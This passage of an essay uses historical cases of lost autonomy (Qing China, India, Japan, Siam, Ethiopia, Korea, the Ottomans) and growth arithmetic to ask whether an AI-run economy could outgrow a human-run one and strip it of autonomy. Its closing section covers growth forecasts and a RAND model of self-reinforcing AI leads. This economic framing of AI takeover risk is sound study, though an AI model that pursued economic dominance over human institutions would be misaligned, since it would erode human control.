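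The government also depended on the gentry, the educated and landowning families who dominated local life. The empire had about 23,000 official posts in the 1880s, including military ones. A county magistrate was always an outsider, and he might govern several hundred thousand people. He needed the gentry to keep order and organise public works, so he could hardly insist that they pay their full share of tax. In one nineteenth-century case in Xinhui, near Canton, a guild of palm-leaf traders refused to pay a higher tax on its trade. To win support, the magistrate called a meeting of the local gentry, but none of them came.

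Even strong emperors gave way to local resistance over taxes. The Kangxi emperor, who reigned from 1661 to 1722, dropped a plan to survey all the empire's land when the gentry resisted, and in 1712 he froze the land tax permanently. His successor tried to bring the unofficial surcharges into the official system, but local magistrates defeated the reform. Official revenue then stayed at around 36 million taels a year until 1850 while the population multiplied.

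Ma and Jared Rubin suggest a further reason in *The Paradox of Power* (2019). No law restrained the emperor, so he could not credibly promise to leave his officials' wealth alone. Keeping his administration weak made it hard for him to find that wealth, and officials could accept low salaries because they expected to keep what they took informally. On this view, the emperor's absolute power was one cause of his low revenue.

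India's rulers faced a similar problem. Gupta, Ma and Roy (2016), in *States and Development*, argue that internal rebellion was a disproportionate threat to the large Asian empires, so they gave up revenue to appease local ruling groups and secure their military support. Open magazine quotes Roy as saying that the Mughals and their successors "were as poor as the peasants they taxed". The East India Company escaped this problem by dealing differently with landlords and lenders. Because it did so within the same economy, India's output must have been large enough to pay for a strong army all along.

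A state also needs a reason to collect more revenue. *Great Revenue Divergence*, an article on why government revenues came to differ so much between countries, argues that neither the demand for revenue nor the supply explains the difference alone. Demand often comes from foreign wars, while supply depends on officials who can find out what people own. The Qing had little of either. By the late eighteenth century they had eliminated most of their foreign rivals, and an army that could cross the Himalayas and defeat the Gurkhas of Nepal must have seemed strong enough.

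Low taxes helped to keep the peace, so they were not simply a mistake. The state still managed to run granaries that held down food prices after bad harvests. Brandt and colleagues report that grain prices rose by 20% to 70% after Chinese crop failures, while in the worst European famines they doubled, tripled or quadrupled. The system worked reasonably well for a large empire with no equal neighbours, but its main weakness became much more dangerous when Britain arrived.

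### How borrowing multiplied British power

A government that borrows can spend many years' taxes during one war. The largest loan it can support is roughly

loan = yearly revenue set aside for interest ÷ interest rate

With £1 million a year for interest, a government can borrow about £33 million at 3% but only £10 million at 10%. Britain could usually borrow cheaply because lenders trusted it to pay. Parliament controlled the taxes that paid the interest, and many of its members and voters owned government debt. By the end of the wars against Napoleon in 1815, Britain's debt was roughly twice its yearly national income.

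The Qing relied on savings rather than borrowing. Ma says in the interview that when Macartney arrived in 1793, the Qianlong emperor had more than two years' tax revenue in silver in a guarded vault in Beijing. The reserve was a sensible precaution, but fighting the White Lotus rebellion soon used up much of it. The Qing would have struggled to borrow as Britain did. Brandt and colleagues write that property in China, especially commercial property, rested on political connections more than on law. The throne already pressed rich merchants for "voluntary" contributions, so a merchant who lent it money would have had no dependable way to get it back.

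Borrowing mattered to Britain in 1839–42 mainly because it had helped to pay for a century of naval wars, which left Britain with the strongest fleet in the world. The war with China itself was small enough to pay for without large loans. Interest on old debts took about half of the government's revenue in the decades after 1815, so it had less to spend than the table of revenues suggests.

### Steamships and the habit of war

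European fleets had long dominated the open sea but could do little on rivers or in shallow water. Daniel Headrick argues in *The Tools of Empire* (1981) that steam changed this. His best-known example is the *Nemesis*, an iron steamer built near Liverpool for the East India Company. It drew only about six feet of water, carried two heavy guns on pivots, and could move against wind and current, so it could attack forts from unexpected directions.

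Headrick argues more broadly that governments usually had reasons to want more territory or better terms of trade, but often judged that the fighting would cost too much. Steamers, and later quinine and quick-firing rifles, made war cheap enough to be worthwhile. This explanation fits China in 1842 well but not India, where the Company won its main wars before it had steamers.

Other historians look for a European advantage that began before steam. Many follow the sociologist Charles Tilly. Pincus and Robinson summarise his argument with his phrase "War made the state, and the state made war". He argued that European states fought so often that only those with strong armies and tax systems survived.

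Philip Hoffman turned a version of this into a mathematical model in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015). Two rulers compete for a prize worth P, such as territory or glory. Each can pay a fixed cost b to set up an army and then decides how much military effort, z, to make. A unit of effort costs the first ruler c₁ and the second c₂. Each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total effort, so the first ruler can expect to gain

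P × z₁ / (z₁ + z₂) − c₁ × z₁ − b

If both rulers fight and choose the effort that is best for them, their total effort is P / (c₁ + c₂). Suppose the second ruler has the higher costs. He will fight only if

P ≥ b × (1 + c₂ / c₁)²

The prize has to be worth at least four times the fixed cost when the two rulers have equal costs, and at least sixteen times the fixed cost when the second ruler's costs are three times the first's. A large empire surrounded by weaker neighbours will therefore meet few serious challengers. Hoffman assumes that armies improve their weapons by using them, so rulers who fight more and spend more on war learn faster.

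European rulers were fairly evenly matched, valued victory highly and could raise the money for war. China was usually much larger than its neighbours, and for centuries its most dangerous enemies were horsemen from the steppe, against whom early guns were not much use. Hoffman estimates that the effective firepower of a French infantryman grew by about 1.5% a year between 1600 and 1750, very fast for the time. In his model, the same constant wars that improved European guns also pushed governments to collect more revenue. *The Formation of the Qing State in Global Perspective* similarly relates Qing military strength to the states around it and to how the dynasty raised money.

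J. C. Sharman disputes much of this in *Empires of the Weak* (2019). He argues that Europeans had no great military advantage over Asian states until well into the eighteenth century, and in some places later. The large, well-drilled armies that fought in Europe almost never went to Asia. The Europeans who did go were few, often worked for private companies, and usually kept their trading posts by deferring to local rulers or finding local allies. They also lost important wars. In 1662 the Chinese commander Koxinga drove the Dutch out of Taiwan, and in 1690 the East India Company, after a failed war against the Mughal emperor, had to ask his pardon and pay a fine.

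Sharman seems right about the period before 1750, at least on land. Hoffman can reply that a few hundred Europeans would not have lasted long so far from home without unusually good ships and forts. But an advantage at sea was never enough to impose a treaty on Beijing. Britain also needed a way to take the war inland, which it had only in the last few years before 1842. In 1793 the Qianlong emperor could reasonably have expected to beat any force that Britain sent, but his grandson, who was emperor in 1842, could not.

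### Was the falling share a cause or a symptom?

The argument from the precedent assumes that an economy with a small share of total output has little bargaining power. China shows that this can also be true of an economy with a large share. On Maddison's figures, China's share of world output rose between 1700 and 1820, while its government's revenue per person roughly halved. Judging China's power by its share of output would have given the impression that it was getting stronger.

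China's later loss of share in world output looks more like a symptom of its lost power than the cause. Mechanised industry gave Britain both faster growth and the steamships that beat China. China's government could not tax, borrow or organise effectively, which made it bad at defending the country and probably also bad at helping it industrialise. Either of these could have caused both the defeats and the falling share. The defeats may also have reduced China's share directly, to the extent that the low tariffs and indemnities that followed slowed its growth.

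Relative growth still mattered after 1842. With subsistence at $400 per person, China's surplus was nearly twice Britain's in 1840 but about half of Britain's in 1870. Even if a reformed Chinese government had taxed as efficiently as Britain did, it would have had difficulty matching Britain's navy in 1840 and much more difficulty thirty years later. So a widening economic gap can make lost autonomy harder to recover even when it did not cause the loss.

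Size did give China some protection. Governing 400 million people would have cost any foreign power far more than the treaties did, which is probably one reason none tried in the nineteenth century. Japan tried to conquer the country after 1937 and took most of the large cities, but it could not force a surrender. India had no such protection in the eighteenth century, because the East India Company could fight Indian states one at a time with hired Indian soldiers.

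A society is in danger when an outside power is able and willing to bring more force against it than its own government can raise in defence. A society with a large share of world output can be in this position, and one with a very small share may avoid it, so a human-run economy could not judge its safety from its share alone.

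## Which slower-growing states kept or regained their autonomy?

Japan, Siam (now Thailand) and Ethiopia kept or regained their autonomy in the age of European empire, although each had a much smaller economy than China or India. In 1913, Japan set its own tariffs and China could not, even though China produced 8.8% of world output and Japan 2.6%, on Maddison's figures. Korea and the Ottoman Empire fared worse. These five cases suggest that slower growth made a state vulnerable, but that its fate also depended on its ability to tax and fight, and on relations among the outside powers.

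### Japan

Until the 1850s Japan restricted Western trade even more tightly than China did. The shoguns, Japan's military rulers, allowed no Europeans except the Dutch to trade there, and only from a small island at Nagasaki. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogun's officials knew what had happened to China in the first Opium War and chose to sign a treaty. Under treaties with five powers in 1858, Japan opened more ports, let foreign consuls try their own nationals, and accepted tariffs that it could not change alone. In 1866 the powers pushed most of its import duties down to about 5%. Japan was then in much the same position as China after the first Opium War, except that it had given up no territory.

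In 1868 a group of samurai, mostly from the south-west, overthrew the shogun in the emperor's name. Within five years the new government had abolished the domains of the regional lords, introduced conscription and begun to replace rice levies with a cash tax of 3% of the assessed value of land. The tax required a national land survey, like the one the Kangxi emperor had abandoned in China. Many peasants and samurai resisted the changes. In 1877 the government cut the rate to 2.5% and defeated a large samurai rebellion.

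Japan took much longer to regain jurisdiction over foreigners. According to Kayaoglu's *Legal Imperialism*, a study of extraterritoriality in Japan, China and the Ottoman Empire, 44 Western courts operated in Japan's treaty ports in the mid-1880s. In 1886 the British freighter *Normanton* sank off the Japanese coast. The British officers and crew escaped in the lifeboats, but every Japanese passenger drowned. A British court in Japan cleared the crew of misconduct. After a public outcry, a second British court sentenced the captain to three months in prison.

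Western governments wanted Japan to adopt law codes like their own before they would give up their courts in Japan. Japan did so, and in a treaty of July 1894 Britain agreed to end its jurisdiction there five years later. Other powers followed, and Japan regained full control of its tariff in 1911. Britain signed about two weeks before Japan declared war on China, so Japan's victory in that war cannot explain Britain's decision, although it probably made other governments quicker to agree.

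Japan secured its autonomy without first catching up economically. On Maddison's figures, its output per person nearly doubled between 1870 and 1913 but was still less than a third of Britain's. However, Japan had to give up much of what the shoguns had tried to protect, including its old laws, its hereditary warrior class and its regional lords.

### Siam and Ethiopia

Siam reformed less than Japan and gave up land to keep its independence. King Mongkut had watched Britain defeat China and neighbouring Burma, and in 1855 he accepted the Bowring Treaty without a war. It capped import duties at 3%, ended most royal trading monopolies and put British subjects under their consul's jurisdiction. The United States and France obtained similar treaties the following year.

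Britain was expanding through Burma and Malaya to Siam's west and south, and France through Indochina to its east. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam gave up its claims to most of Laos. It handed three provinces in western Cambodia to France in 1907 and four Malay states to Britain in 1909. In return, France gave up jurisdiction over its Asian subjects in Siam, and Britain gave up most of its jurisdiction there. Siam regained control of its tariffs in the mid-1920s. Kayaoglu dates the end of British extraterritoriality in Siam to 1937.

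Mongkut's son, King Chulalongkorn, set up a central treasury, sent salaried officials to the provinces and introduced conscription. These reforms made it harder for foreigners to claim that Siam was too disorderly to govern itself. But its army could not have beaten Britain or France. Siam survived mainly because the two empires preferred a weak neighbour to a border with each other, and in 1896 they agreed to leave its central river valley alone.

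Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely than other states to lose their independence. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer first, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) considers a different explanation, that territorial disputes could both turn a state into a buffer and destroy it. Siam was lucky under either explanation, because Britain and France put their promise to leave it alone in writing and then had good reasons to keep it, including a shared fear of Germany after 1904.

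Ethiopia, unlike Siam, kept its independence by winning a war. In 1889 Emperor Menelik II signed the Treaty of Wuchale with Italy. The Italian text required him to conduct foreign relations through Italy, while the Amharic text only allowed him to. Italy used its version to claim a protectorate, and Menelik renounced the treaty. At Adwa in March 1896, between 73,000 and 100,000 Ethiopian soldiers met an Italian force of under 18,000 and killed or captured more than half of it. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October, and Britain and France soon signed treaties with Menelik as an equal.

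Ethiopia had almost no industry, and Italy was far ahead on any measure of net resources. But Italy had to ship its army overseas and march it into the mountains, while Emperor Menelik could feed his army from the countryside. He had also bought or received modern rifles from France, Russia and Italy, each of which had at some point wanted his friendship.

Ethiopia's victory at Adwa in 1896 kept Italy out for four decades. In 1935 Italy invaded again with aircraft and poison gas, and by May 1936 it had taken the capital. British and Ethiopian forces drove the Italians out in 1941. A slower economy can win once and still be in more danger a generation later. Ethiopia had closed the gap in rifles by buying them, but by 1935 the Italian army had moved on to weapons that Ethiopia could neither make nor afford in any number.

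### Korea and the Ottoman Empire

Korea kept Westerners out for longer than Japan did and lost its independence completely. It drove off a French expedition in 1866 and an American one in 1871. Japan then sent warships and, in 1876, imposed a treaty with terms much like those it was trying to escape itself. Korea had to open its ports and let Japanese consuls try Japanese subjects.

The Korean court began to reform its army and administration in the 1880s, but its factions sought support from different foreign powers. When peasants rebelled in 1894, China and Japan both sent troops and were soon at war with each other. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, which removed the two powers that might have opposed it in Korea. Britain was by then Japan's ally, and the United States raised no objection. Japan made Korea a protectorate in November 1905 and annexed it in 1910.

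The Ottoman Empire ruled Turkey and much of the Middle East and the Balkans. From the sixteenth century its sultans granted European merchants privileges, known as capitulations, that exempted them from local courts and many local taxes. The sultans were militarily strong at the time and wanted the trade. As the empire weakened, the privileges became a burden it could not remove. In 1856 the Treaty of Paris nominally admitted the empire to the Concert of Europe, the club of great powers. The capitulations stayed in force, although *A Victorian Embarrassment* points out that they were hard to reconcile with the full sovereignty that admission implied.

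Even small countries could use extraterritorial rights against the Ottoman government. In 1905 a bomb meant for the sultan killed 26 people, and a Belgian, Charles Edouard Joris, confessed to preparing and placing it. An Ottoman court sentenced him to death. Belgium insisted that only its consul could try him, and, as Kayaoglu recounts, the Ottoman government eventually released him.

The Ottomans reformed their army, schools and laws, but paid for part of this with foreign loans, which began during the Crimean War of the 1850s. The government defaulted in 1875, and six years later it assigned a large part of its revenue, including taxes on salt and tobacco, to a Public Debt Administration run by representatives of its creditors. Japan took only two small foreign loans before 1897, so it had few creditors who could make such demands.

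Rivalry between the great powers slowed the Ottoman Empire's break-up but didn't stop it. Britain supported the Ottomans against Russia for much of the nineteenth century, yet occupied Egypt in 1882. France took Algeria and Tunisia, and the Balkan states won their independence or seized land. The empire joined the losing side in the First World War and collapsed. Turkish nationalists then defeated an attempt to partition what was left. In 1923, while Turkey's economy was in ruins, the Treaty of Lausanne ended the capitulations, which had let foreign courts operate in the country.

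### Comparing the cases

| Case | Closure to Western trade | Growth | Fiscal and military reform | Rivalry among outside powers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Almost complete until 1854 | Slow, then faster than Britain's after 1870 | Early and thorough | Moderate | Regained courts in 1899 and tariff in 1911 |
| Siam | Partial until 1855 | Slow | Moderate | Strong, but settled by agreement | Lost territory, stayed independent |
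| Ethiopia | Little trade, no strict ban | No reliable estimates | Large army with imported rifles, little money revenue | Strong | Independent, except in 1936–41 |
| Korea | Almost complete until 1876 | Slow | Late and often interrupted | Strong until Japan won in 1905 | Annexed in 1910 |
| Ottoman Empire | Open | Moderate, slower than western Europe's | Extensive, partly on credit | Strong | Formally sovereign, with foreign courts and debt control |
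| China | One port until 1842 | Total output almost flat | Arsenals and a navy, weak taxation | Strong from the 1890s | Lost tariff and courts by treaty, regained most by 1943 |
| India | Open | Slow | Some in the successor states, less effective than the Company's | Britain and France, until the French threat faded | Conquered, independent in 1947 |

Slow growth cannot explain why some of these states lost their independence and others did not. Apart from Japan, none kept pace with industrial Europe, yet one became a British colony, Korea became a Japanese colony, and others kept some or nearly all of their independence. Shutting Westerners out does not explain the difference either, since Japan and Korea both did so. However, Korea opened later, which left it about two decades behind Japan in adopting foreign weapons and administration.

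Reform looks more useful, as in Japan, but the Ottomans also reformed a great deal and still lost control of part of their revenue. The reforms that helped most gave a government more tax revenue of its own. Rivalry among outside powers protected Siam while neither rival could take the country easily, but in Korea the rivals fought and the winner took the country.

### How much can so few cases prove?

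Even if each of the four possible causes in the table could take only two values, such as strong or weak, there would be 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and seven cases can cover fewer than half of them. For example, no state in the table reformed as thoroughly as Japan while strong rivals fought over it, so nobody can tell from these cases whether Japanese-style reform would have preserved Korea's autonomy.

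The cases also affected one another. Siam and Japan made concessions early because they had seen China lose. Japan's success was a direct cause of Korea's failure. Hindsight also affects how historians describe reform. In the 1880s China's new navy had bigger ships than Japan's, and many foreign observers thought it stronger. Had China won in 1894, historians might now describe its Self-Strengthening Movement as early and thorough.

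Kayaoglu's list of 16 places where Britain had extraterritorial courts gives a larger sample, which offers some protection against picking convenient examples. In 11 of them, including Egypt, Morocco, Madagascar and Korea, the courts ended because an imperial power occupied the place or made it a protectorate. Only Japan, Turkey, Iran, Thailand and China (31%) negotiated an end to the courts. If the 16 cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 14% to 56%, but the real uncertainty is greater because a few empires made most of the decisions.

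On this evidence, a state that had already lost part of its autonomy was more likely to lose the rest than to regain what it had lost. The five that regained it were mostly large or long-established, and four of them did so only after the First World War.

Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein (2012), in *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization*, used a much bigger sample of 111 non-European countries, of which western European powers colonised 92. They estimated the chance of colonisation with a logit model, which turns a weighted sum of a country's characteristics into a probability between 0 and 1:

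probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …)))

Each x is a characteristic, such as distance from Europe, and each a is a weight estimated from the data. Countries with a longer history of farming and of organised states, or with more advanced technology in 1500, were less likely to become colonies. So were those further from Europe or from the equator. A kilometre of land deterred colonisers 11 to 16 times as much as a kilometre of sea, roughly the ratio of land to sea transport costs before railways. The full model had a fit of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the early-development variables alone had a fit of 0.25. The published version, *Who was colonized and when?* (Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman, 2016), again found that early development made colonisation less likely.

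In this model, location and conditions in 1500 predict a good deal about which countries were colonised. This is evidence that nineteenth-century growth alone did not decide who kept their independence. But the model leaves out nineteenth-century growth, so it cannot show that growth was unimportant. It also measures colonisation rather than autonomy. Ertan and colleagues count China as never colonised despite its treaties, and South Korea too, because its coloniser was Japan. India was colonised even though few places had older farming or states.

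Latin America's experience is also hard to explain by economic weakness. Its states were far weaker than Britain or France, and foreigners there complained of unfair courts just as they did in Asia. Residents of Uruguay even asked for consular courts. Yet Kayaoglu finds that Western states never imposed extraterritoriality in Latin America, while minor powers such as Belgium, Greece and Switzerland had it in the Ottoman Empire or China. He argues that power and self-interest cannot explain this pattern, and that Western jurists reserved legal sovereignty for "civilised" states, among which they counted those of Latin America but not those of Asia.

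He is probably right that ideas determined who could claim which rights. But those rights still had to be backed by force, as when European navies intervened in Latin America to collect debts. Ideas about civilisation also gave Japan a way to regain autonomy that force alone would not have, since Japan could meet the stated conditions by changing its laws.

### How China and India regained control

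China and India both regained their autonomy when their shares of world output were near their lowest, at around 5% each by 1950. They are the best evidence against the claim that a small share of world output leads to a loss of autonomy.

China regained control of its tariff first. Because of the most-favoured-nation clauses, it needed all the treaty powers to agree. The United States did so in 1928, Britain followed later that year, and Japan was the last major power to agree, in 1930. By the mid-1930s Chinese import duties averaged more than 20%.

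The First World War had begun to divide the treaty powers. China declared war on Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1917 and cancelled their privileges, and the Soviet government gave up Russia's in 1924. The other powers still kept a united front on extraterritoriality at the Washington Conference of 1921, according to Kayaoglu, but their privileges were becoming harder to keep. In May 1925 police under British command shot demonstrators in Shanghai, and a strike and boycott against Hong Kong followed, lasting over a year. Between 1926 and 1928 the Nationalist Party's army brought much of the country under one government. Britain, which had the most trade to lose, chose to concede rather than fight.

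China regained its legal sovereignty when Britain and the United States gave up their courts there in treaties signed on 11 January 1943. The treaties are weaker evidence of regained autonomy than the recovery of the tariff, because Japan occupied many of China's richest cities at the time, including Shanghai and most of the other main treaty ports. The two governments were giving up rights they could hardly use, and they wanted to keep China in the war.

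In India, the balance between the benefits and costs of empire had changed. A rough way to set out an empire's reasoning is

net gain = revenue + trade advantages + strategic value − garrisons − administration − cost of suppressing revolt

A colony's share of world output is not part of this calculation, so it could fall for a century without changing the cost of holding the colony.

Britain's gains from ruling India had been shrinking, partly because India now put high tariffs on Lancashire's cloth. Mass nationalism also made India harder and more expensive to rule. Mainly educated professionals had founded the Indian National Congress in 1885, but the party became a mass movement under Mohandas Gandhi after the First World War. Its supporters refused to buy British cloth, pay certain taxes or cooperate with officials. When Congress demanded in 1942 that Britain leave at once, the authorities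 arrested its leaders and used dozens of army battalions to put down the protests that followed.

The Second World War then turned Britain from India's creditor into its debtor. Britain had agreed to pay for much of India's war effort overseas and did so largely on credit, so by 1945 it owed India about £1.3 billion. Britain's national debt was more than twice its yearly income, and in 1946 it needed a large American loan. Sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied that February. The East India Company had conquered India with Indian soldiers, lenders and taxpayers, and Britain could no longer be sure of any of the three. It left in August 1947, partitioning the country into India and Pakistan amid violence that killed at least several hundred thousand people.

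A change in international norms also helped these states to stay independent. Fazal found that violent state death, meaning conquest and occupation, virtually ceased after 1945, and that a state's power was only weakly related to its survival. In her book *State Death*, she credits the United States with establishing a global norm against conquest. Nuclear weapons and the Cold War balance may explain part of the change, and the norm has not always held. A coalition reversed Iraq's seizure of Kuwait within months in 1991, but Russia has annexed parts of Ukraine since 2014.

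Demands for self-determination, which both the United States and the Soviet Union supported when it suited them, mattered more in Britain's departure from India than the norm against conquest, which protects only states that are already independent. After independence, that norm meant a poor country no longer had to match a rich one's army to keep control of its own courts and tariffs.

Economic recovery came later still. Maddison's *Shares of the Rich and the Rest in the World Economy* describes considerable catch-up by Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore by the 1970s, followed by a surge in China and the start of one in India. Chinese and Indian growth took off only decades after 1947, so autonomy did not produce it quickly. But both countries were able to govern themselves without first regaining their economic weight.

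A defender of the argument from the precedent could answer that China and India regained their autonomy largely because the faster-growing powers had exhausted themselves in two world wars. That seems fair, though incomplete. A subordinated society cannot count on its rulers ruining one another, and Indians waited 190 years after the Battle of Plassey for independence. Nationalism depended less on luck, because Indians and Chinese people organised it themselves. But strikes, boycotts and tax refusal worked because the ruling power still depended on the people it ruled.

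### Britain's own relative decline

Britain's share of world output fell in the first half of the twentieth century, but no foreign power took over its courts or taxes. In a book on great powers in decline, MacDonald and Parent date two turning points for Britain to 1872 and 1908. On the Maddison figures they use, the United States overtook Britain in total output around the first date, and Germany did around the second.

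Britain adjusted by reducing its commitments, a policy called retrenchment. It made an alliance with Japan in 1902, settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, and brought much of its fleet home. *Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent, 2011) compared 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power lost a place in the ranking by output for at least five years. International Security's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a summary of the research, reports that between 11 and 15 of the declining powers retrenched. Six of the 15 recovered their former rank, while none of the powers that failed to retrench did. In only one to four cases did war break out around the time the declining power was overtaken.

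Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, agrees with their general argument but objects that ranking countries by output misses declines that people feared or believed in at the time. Russia's growing military strength alarmed Germany's leaders in July 1914, and Zelikow thinks this fear, together with Russia's new confidence, shaped the crisis that led to war. So relative decline may be more dangerous than the count of 18 cases implies, even when the declining power is strong.

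The sample also contains only great powers, which start with large armies and capable governments. Britain's case was mild in other ways too. Between 1913 and 1950 its output grew by 1.2% a year and the rest of the world's by 1.9%, a gap less than half the size of the one China and India faced. In 1950 its output per person was still more than three times the world average. The United States, which replaced it as the leading power, was an ally that shared its language, had a similar political system and did not want to govern it.

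Even so, Britain lost some freedom of action. In 1956 it invaded Egypt with France and Israel to regain control of the Suez Canal. The United States opposed the invasion and blocked financial help while investors were selling the pound, and Britain withdrew within weeks. Britain depended on dollars that only American officials could release, so they did not need to threaten force.

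## How quickly could an AI-run economy outgrow a human-run one?

An AI-run economy could reduce a human-run one to a small share of their combined output within a decade or two, or it could take centuries. How long it takes depends mainly on the gap between their growth rates. Forecasts of AI's effect on growth range from almost no change to rates that no large economy has ever sustained.

### The arithmetic of larger gaps

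As China and India's share of world output fell from about half to about a tenth, their output shrank by a factor of 9.05 relative to everyone else's. At any gap g in yearly growth rates, the same fall takes

years = ln(9.05) / g = 2.20 / g

An AI-run economy would start much smaller than the rest of the world was in 1820. If people produced 99% of output at the start, the ratio of human-run to AI-run output would have to shrink by a factor of 891 before the human-run share fell to 10%. The natural log of 891 is 6.79, which replaces 2.20 in the calculation.

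| Gap in growth rates (points a year) | Years to fall from 49% to 10% | Years to fall from 99% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 680 |
| 1.7 | 130 | 400 |
| 10 | 22 | 68 |
| 30 | 7 | 23 |

An AI-run economy that starts small therefore gives people more time, but only 16 extra years when the gap in growth rates is 30 percentage points. The formula treats growth as continuous. If the AI-run economy instead ends each year 30% larger than it began and the human-run one stands still, the seven years in the table become a little over eight.

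### Who expects gaps that large?

The highest forecasts come from people who expect AI to replace human labour in both research and production. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's article on whether one country could outgrow the rest, estimates that soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, the stock of machines and factories could double in about a year. He thinks it could double in weeks at the limits of technology.

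Most economists expect far slower growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey, covered economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, unusually accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with official and private baselines of about 2%. In the survey's "rapid" scenario, AI systems outperform people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, and the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year if it happened.

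These forecasts are for total growth, which is an average of the two economies:

total growth = (AI-run share × its growth rate) + (human-run share × its growth rate)

If the AI-run economy had 1% of output and grew by 30% a year while the rest grew by 2%, total growth would at first be about 2.3%, which would not seem unusual. But after 24 years at these rates, the AI-run economy would be more than five times the size of today's whole economy, while growth of 3.5% a year would multiply the US economy by only 2.3. So the economists' forecasts are compatible with a very large gap in growth rates for some years, but not with one that lasts until 2050.

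According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), forecasts differ so much largely because AI researchers anticipate AGI and economists typically do not. But economists expected only modest growth even in the survey's rapid scenario, so this can't be the whole explanation. They probably also put more weight on bottlenecks. If AI does nine-tenths of the work but people still have to do the rest, the human tenth can hold back everything else. Davidson assumes that AI and robots can do all the work.

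Estimates based on current AI systems are also far below 10 points a year. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, in which each year of progress in language models cut the time a task took by 8%. Combined with an estimate of how many tasks AI can help with, this implies productivity growth of about 20% over a decade, or 1.8% a year. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu, who devised the method, estimated less than 1% for the whole decade. Both calculations are poor evidence against explosive growth because they leave out the possibility that AI speeds up research, which such growth depends on.

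### Has AI changed growth yet?

AI has not yet visibly changed aggregate growth. American output grew 2% to 3% a year from 2023 to 2025, close to its average over the previous decade. Part of that growth came from building data centres, which counts towards GDP even if the AI they run never raises productivity.

The AI-run economy may be too small to show up in world growth figures. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that spending on cloud infrastructure reached $102.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025, 25% more than a year earlier. At a yearly rate, that is about 0.4% of world output. Even if AI systems had run all of it, which they did not, its 25% growth would have added only about a tenth of a percentage point to world growth. World growth figures are therefore weak evidence about future growth.

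### Growth that speeds up with size

Two countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size forever. Davidson argues that AGI would change this, because a country could turn its output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for more workers. In his simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, which gives

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

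Here Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years, and k is a constant that links size to growth. Suppose one economy starts at 150 and at first grows by 3% a year, while another starts at 100 and at first grows by 2%. The larger economy's share of their combined output is 60% at the start, 69% after 20 years, 86% after 30 and 98% after 33. Under the equation, the larger economy's output becomes infinite a few months later, so the equation can only describe a phase of growth before physical limits set in.

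The output gap is easier to understand as a lead in time. At 3% growth, a country with 50% more output than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, the lead stays at 14 years. But once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much as its rival.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could still trade with one another, and as the larger bloc they would outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else on its own.

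Davidson thinks the leader in AI might pass this threshold, and he compares it to Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold, from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. American output is now about a third of everyone else's combined. If that ratio rose eightfold, the United States would produce 72% of the world total. The same calculation gives China two-thirds.

The comparison with Britain overstates the effect of industrialization, because much of the eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output came before the factories. On Maddison's figures, that share was already 2.9% in 1700 and 5.2% in 1820. It roughly tripled between 1700 and 1870, and a threefold rise would take the United States to exactly half of world output. But Davidson's argument does not depend on one country. By his figures, the United States and its main allies together already produce slightly more than half.

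A bloc that stopped trading would lose suppliers it could not quickly replace, such as the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. In Davidson's example, ending trade cuts everyone's output to a third. If output then doubled every year, the leader would recover in less than two years, so it might accept the loss or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

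He is less sure about technological diffusion. AI systems would be most valuable combined with workers and factories, and most of those are outside the United States. An American AI company could earn a lot by teaching a German factory to build robots, but the robots would then be in Germany. Competing companies would sell such services unless their government stopped them, which would make the United States poorer in the short run.

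Davidson also considers whether a single AI company could outgrow the world, which is closer to an AI-run economy growing inside a human-run one. Suppose the company owned machines and buildings worth $1 trillion, had nine months before rivals caught up, and had to overtake about $400 trillion owned by everyone else. Its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine months. He would still bet against this, although he came to think it more plausible after publishing the article.

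### The RAND model

Sytsma models a leading bloc and a following one, and asks when a temporary lead in AGI becomes permanent. He tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the chips and data centres available to run it. Some versions of the model also include the gap in other capital. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so it is zero when the two blocs are equal.

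When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start is over, two equations describe what happens:

yearly change in quality gap = λ₁ × quality gap + β × use gap

yearly change in use gap = ρ × quality gap + λ₂ × use gap

A negative λ₁ or λ₂ means that a gap tends to close by itself, as the follower copies the leader. A value of −0.14 would halve it in five years. β measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it, and ρ measures how much better AI encourages wider use. Even when both gaps would close by themselves, they widen together if

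β × ρ > λ₁ × λ₂

In one of Sytsma's illustrations, β and ρ are both 0.9 and both λs are −0.2. The left side is then 0.81 and the right side 0.04, so the leader pulls away despite rapid copying.

A shortage of chips slows the leader at first because it lacks the hardware to run more AI. But a richer bloc can afford to build more hardware, which lets it use more AI, learn more and become richer still. In that case, the shortage ends up protecting the leader. The model also allows for an intelligence explosion, in which better AI directly speeds up the development of better AI. λ₁ is then positive, and the quality gap widens even without the other loops.

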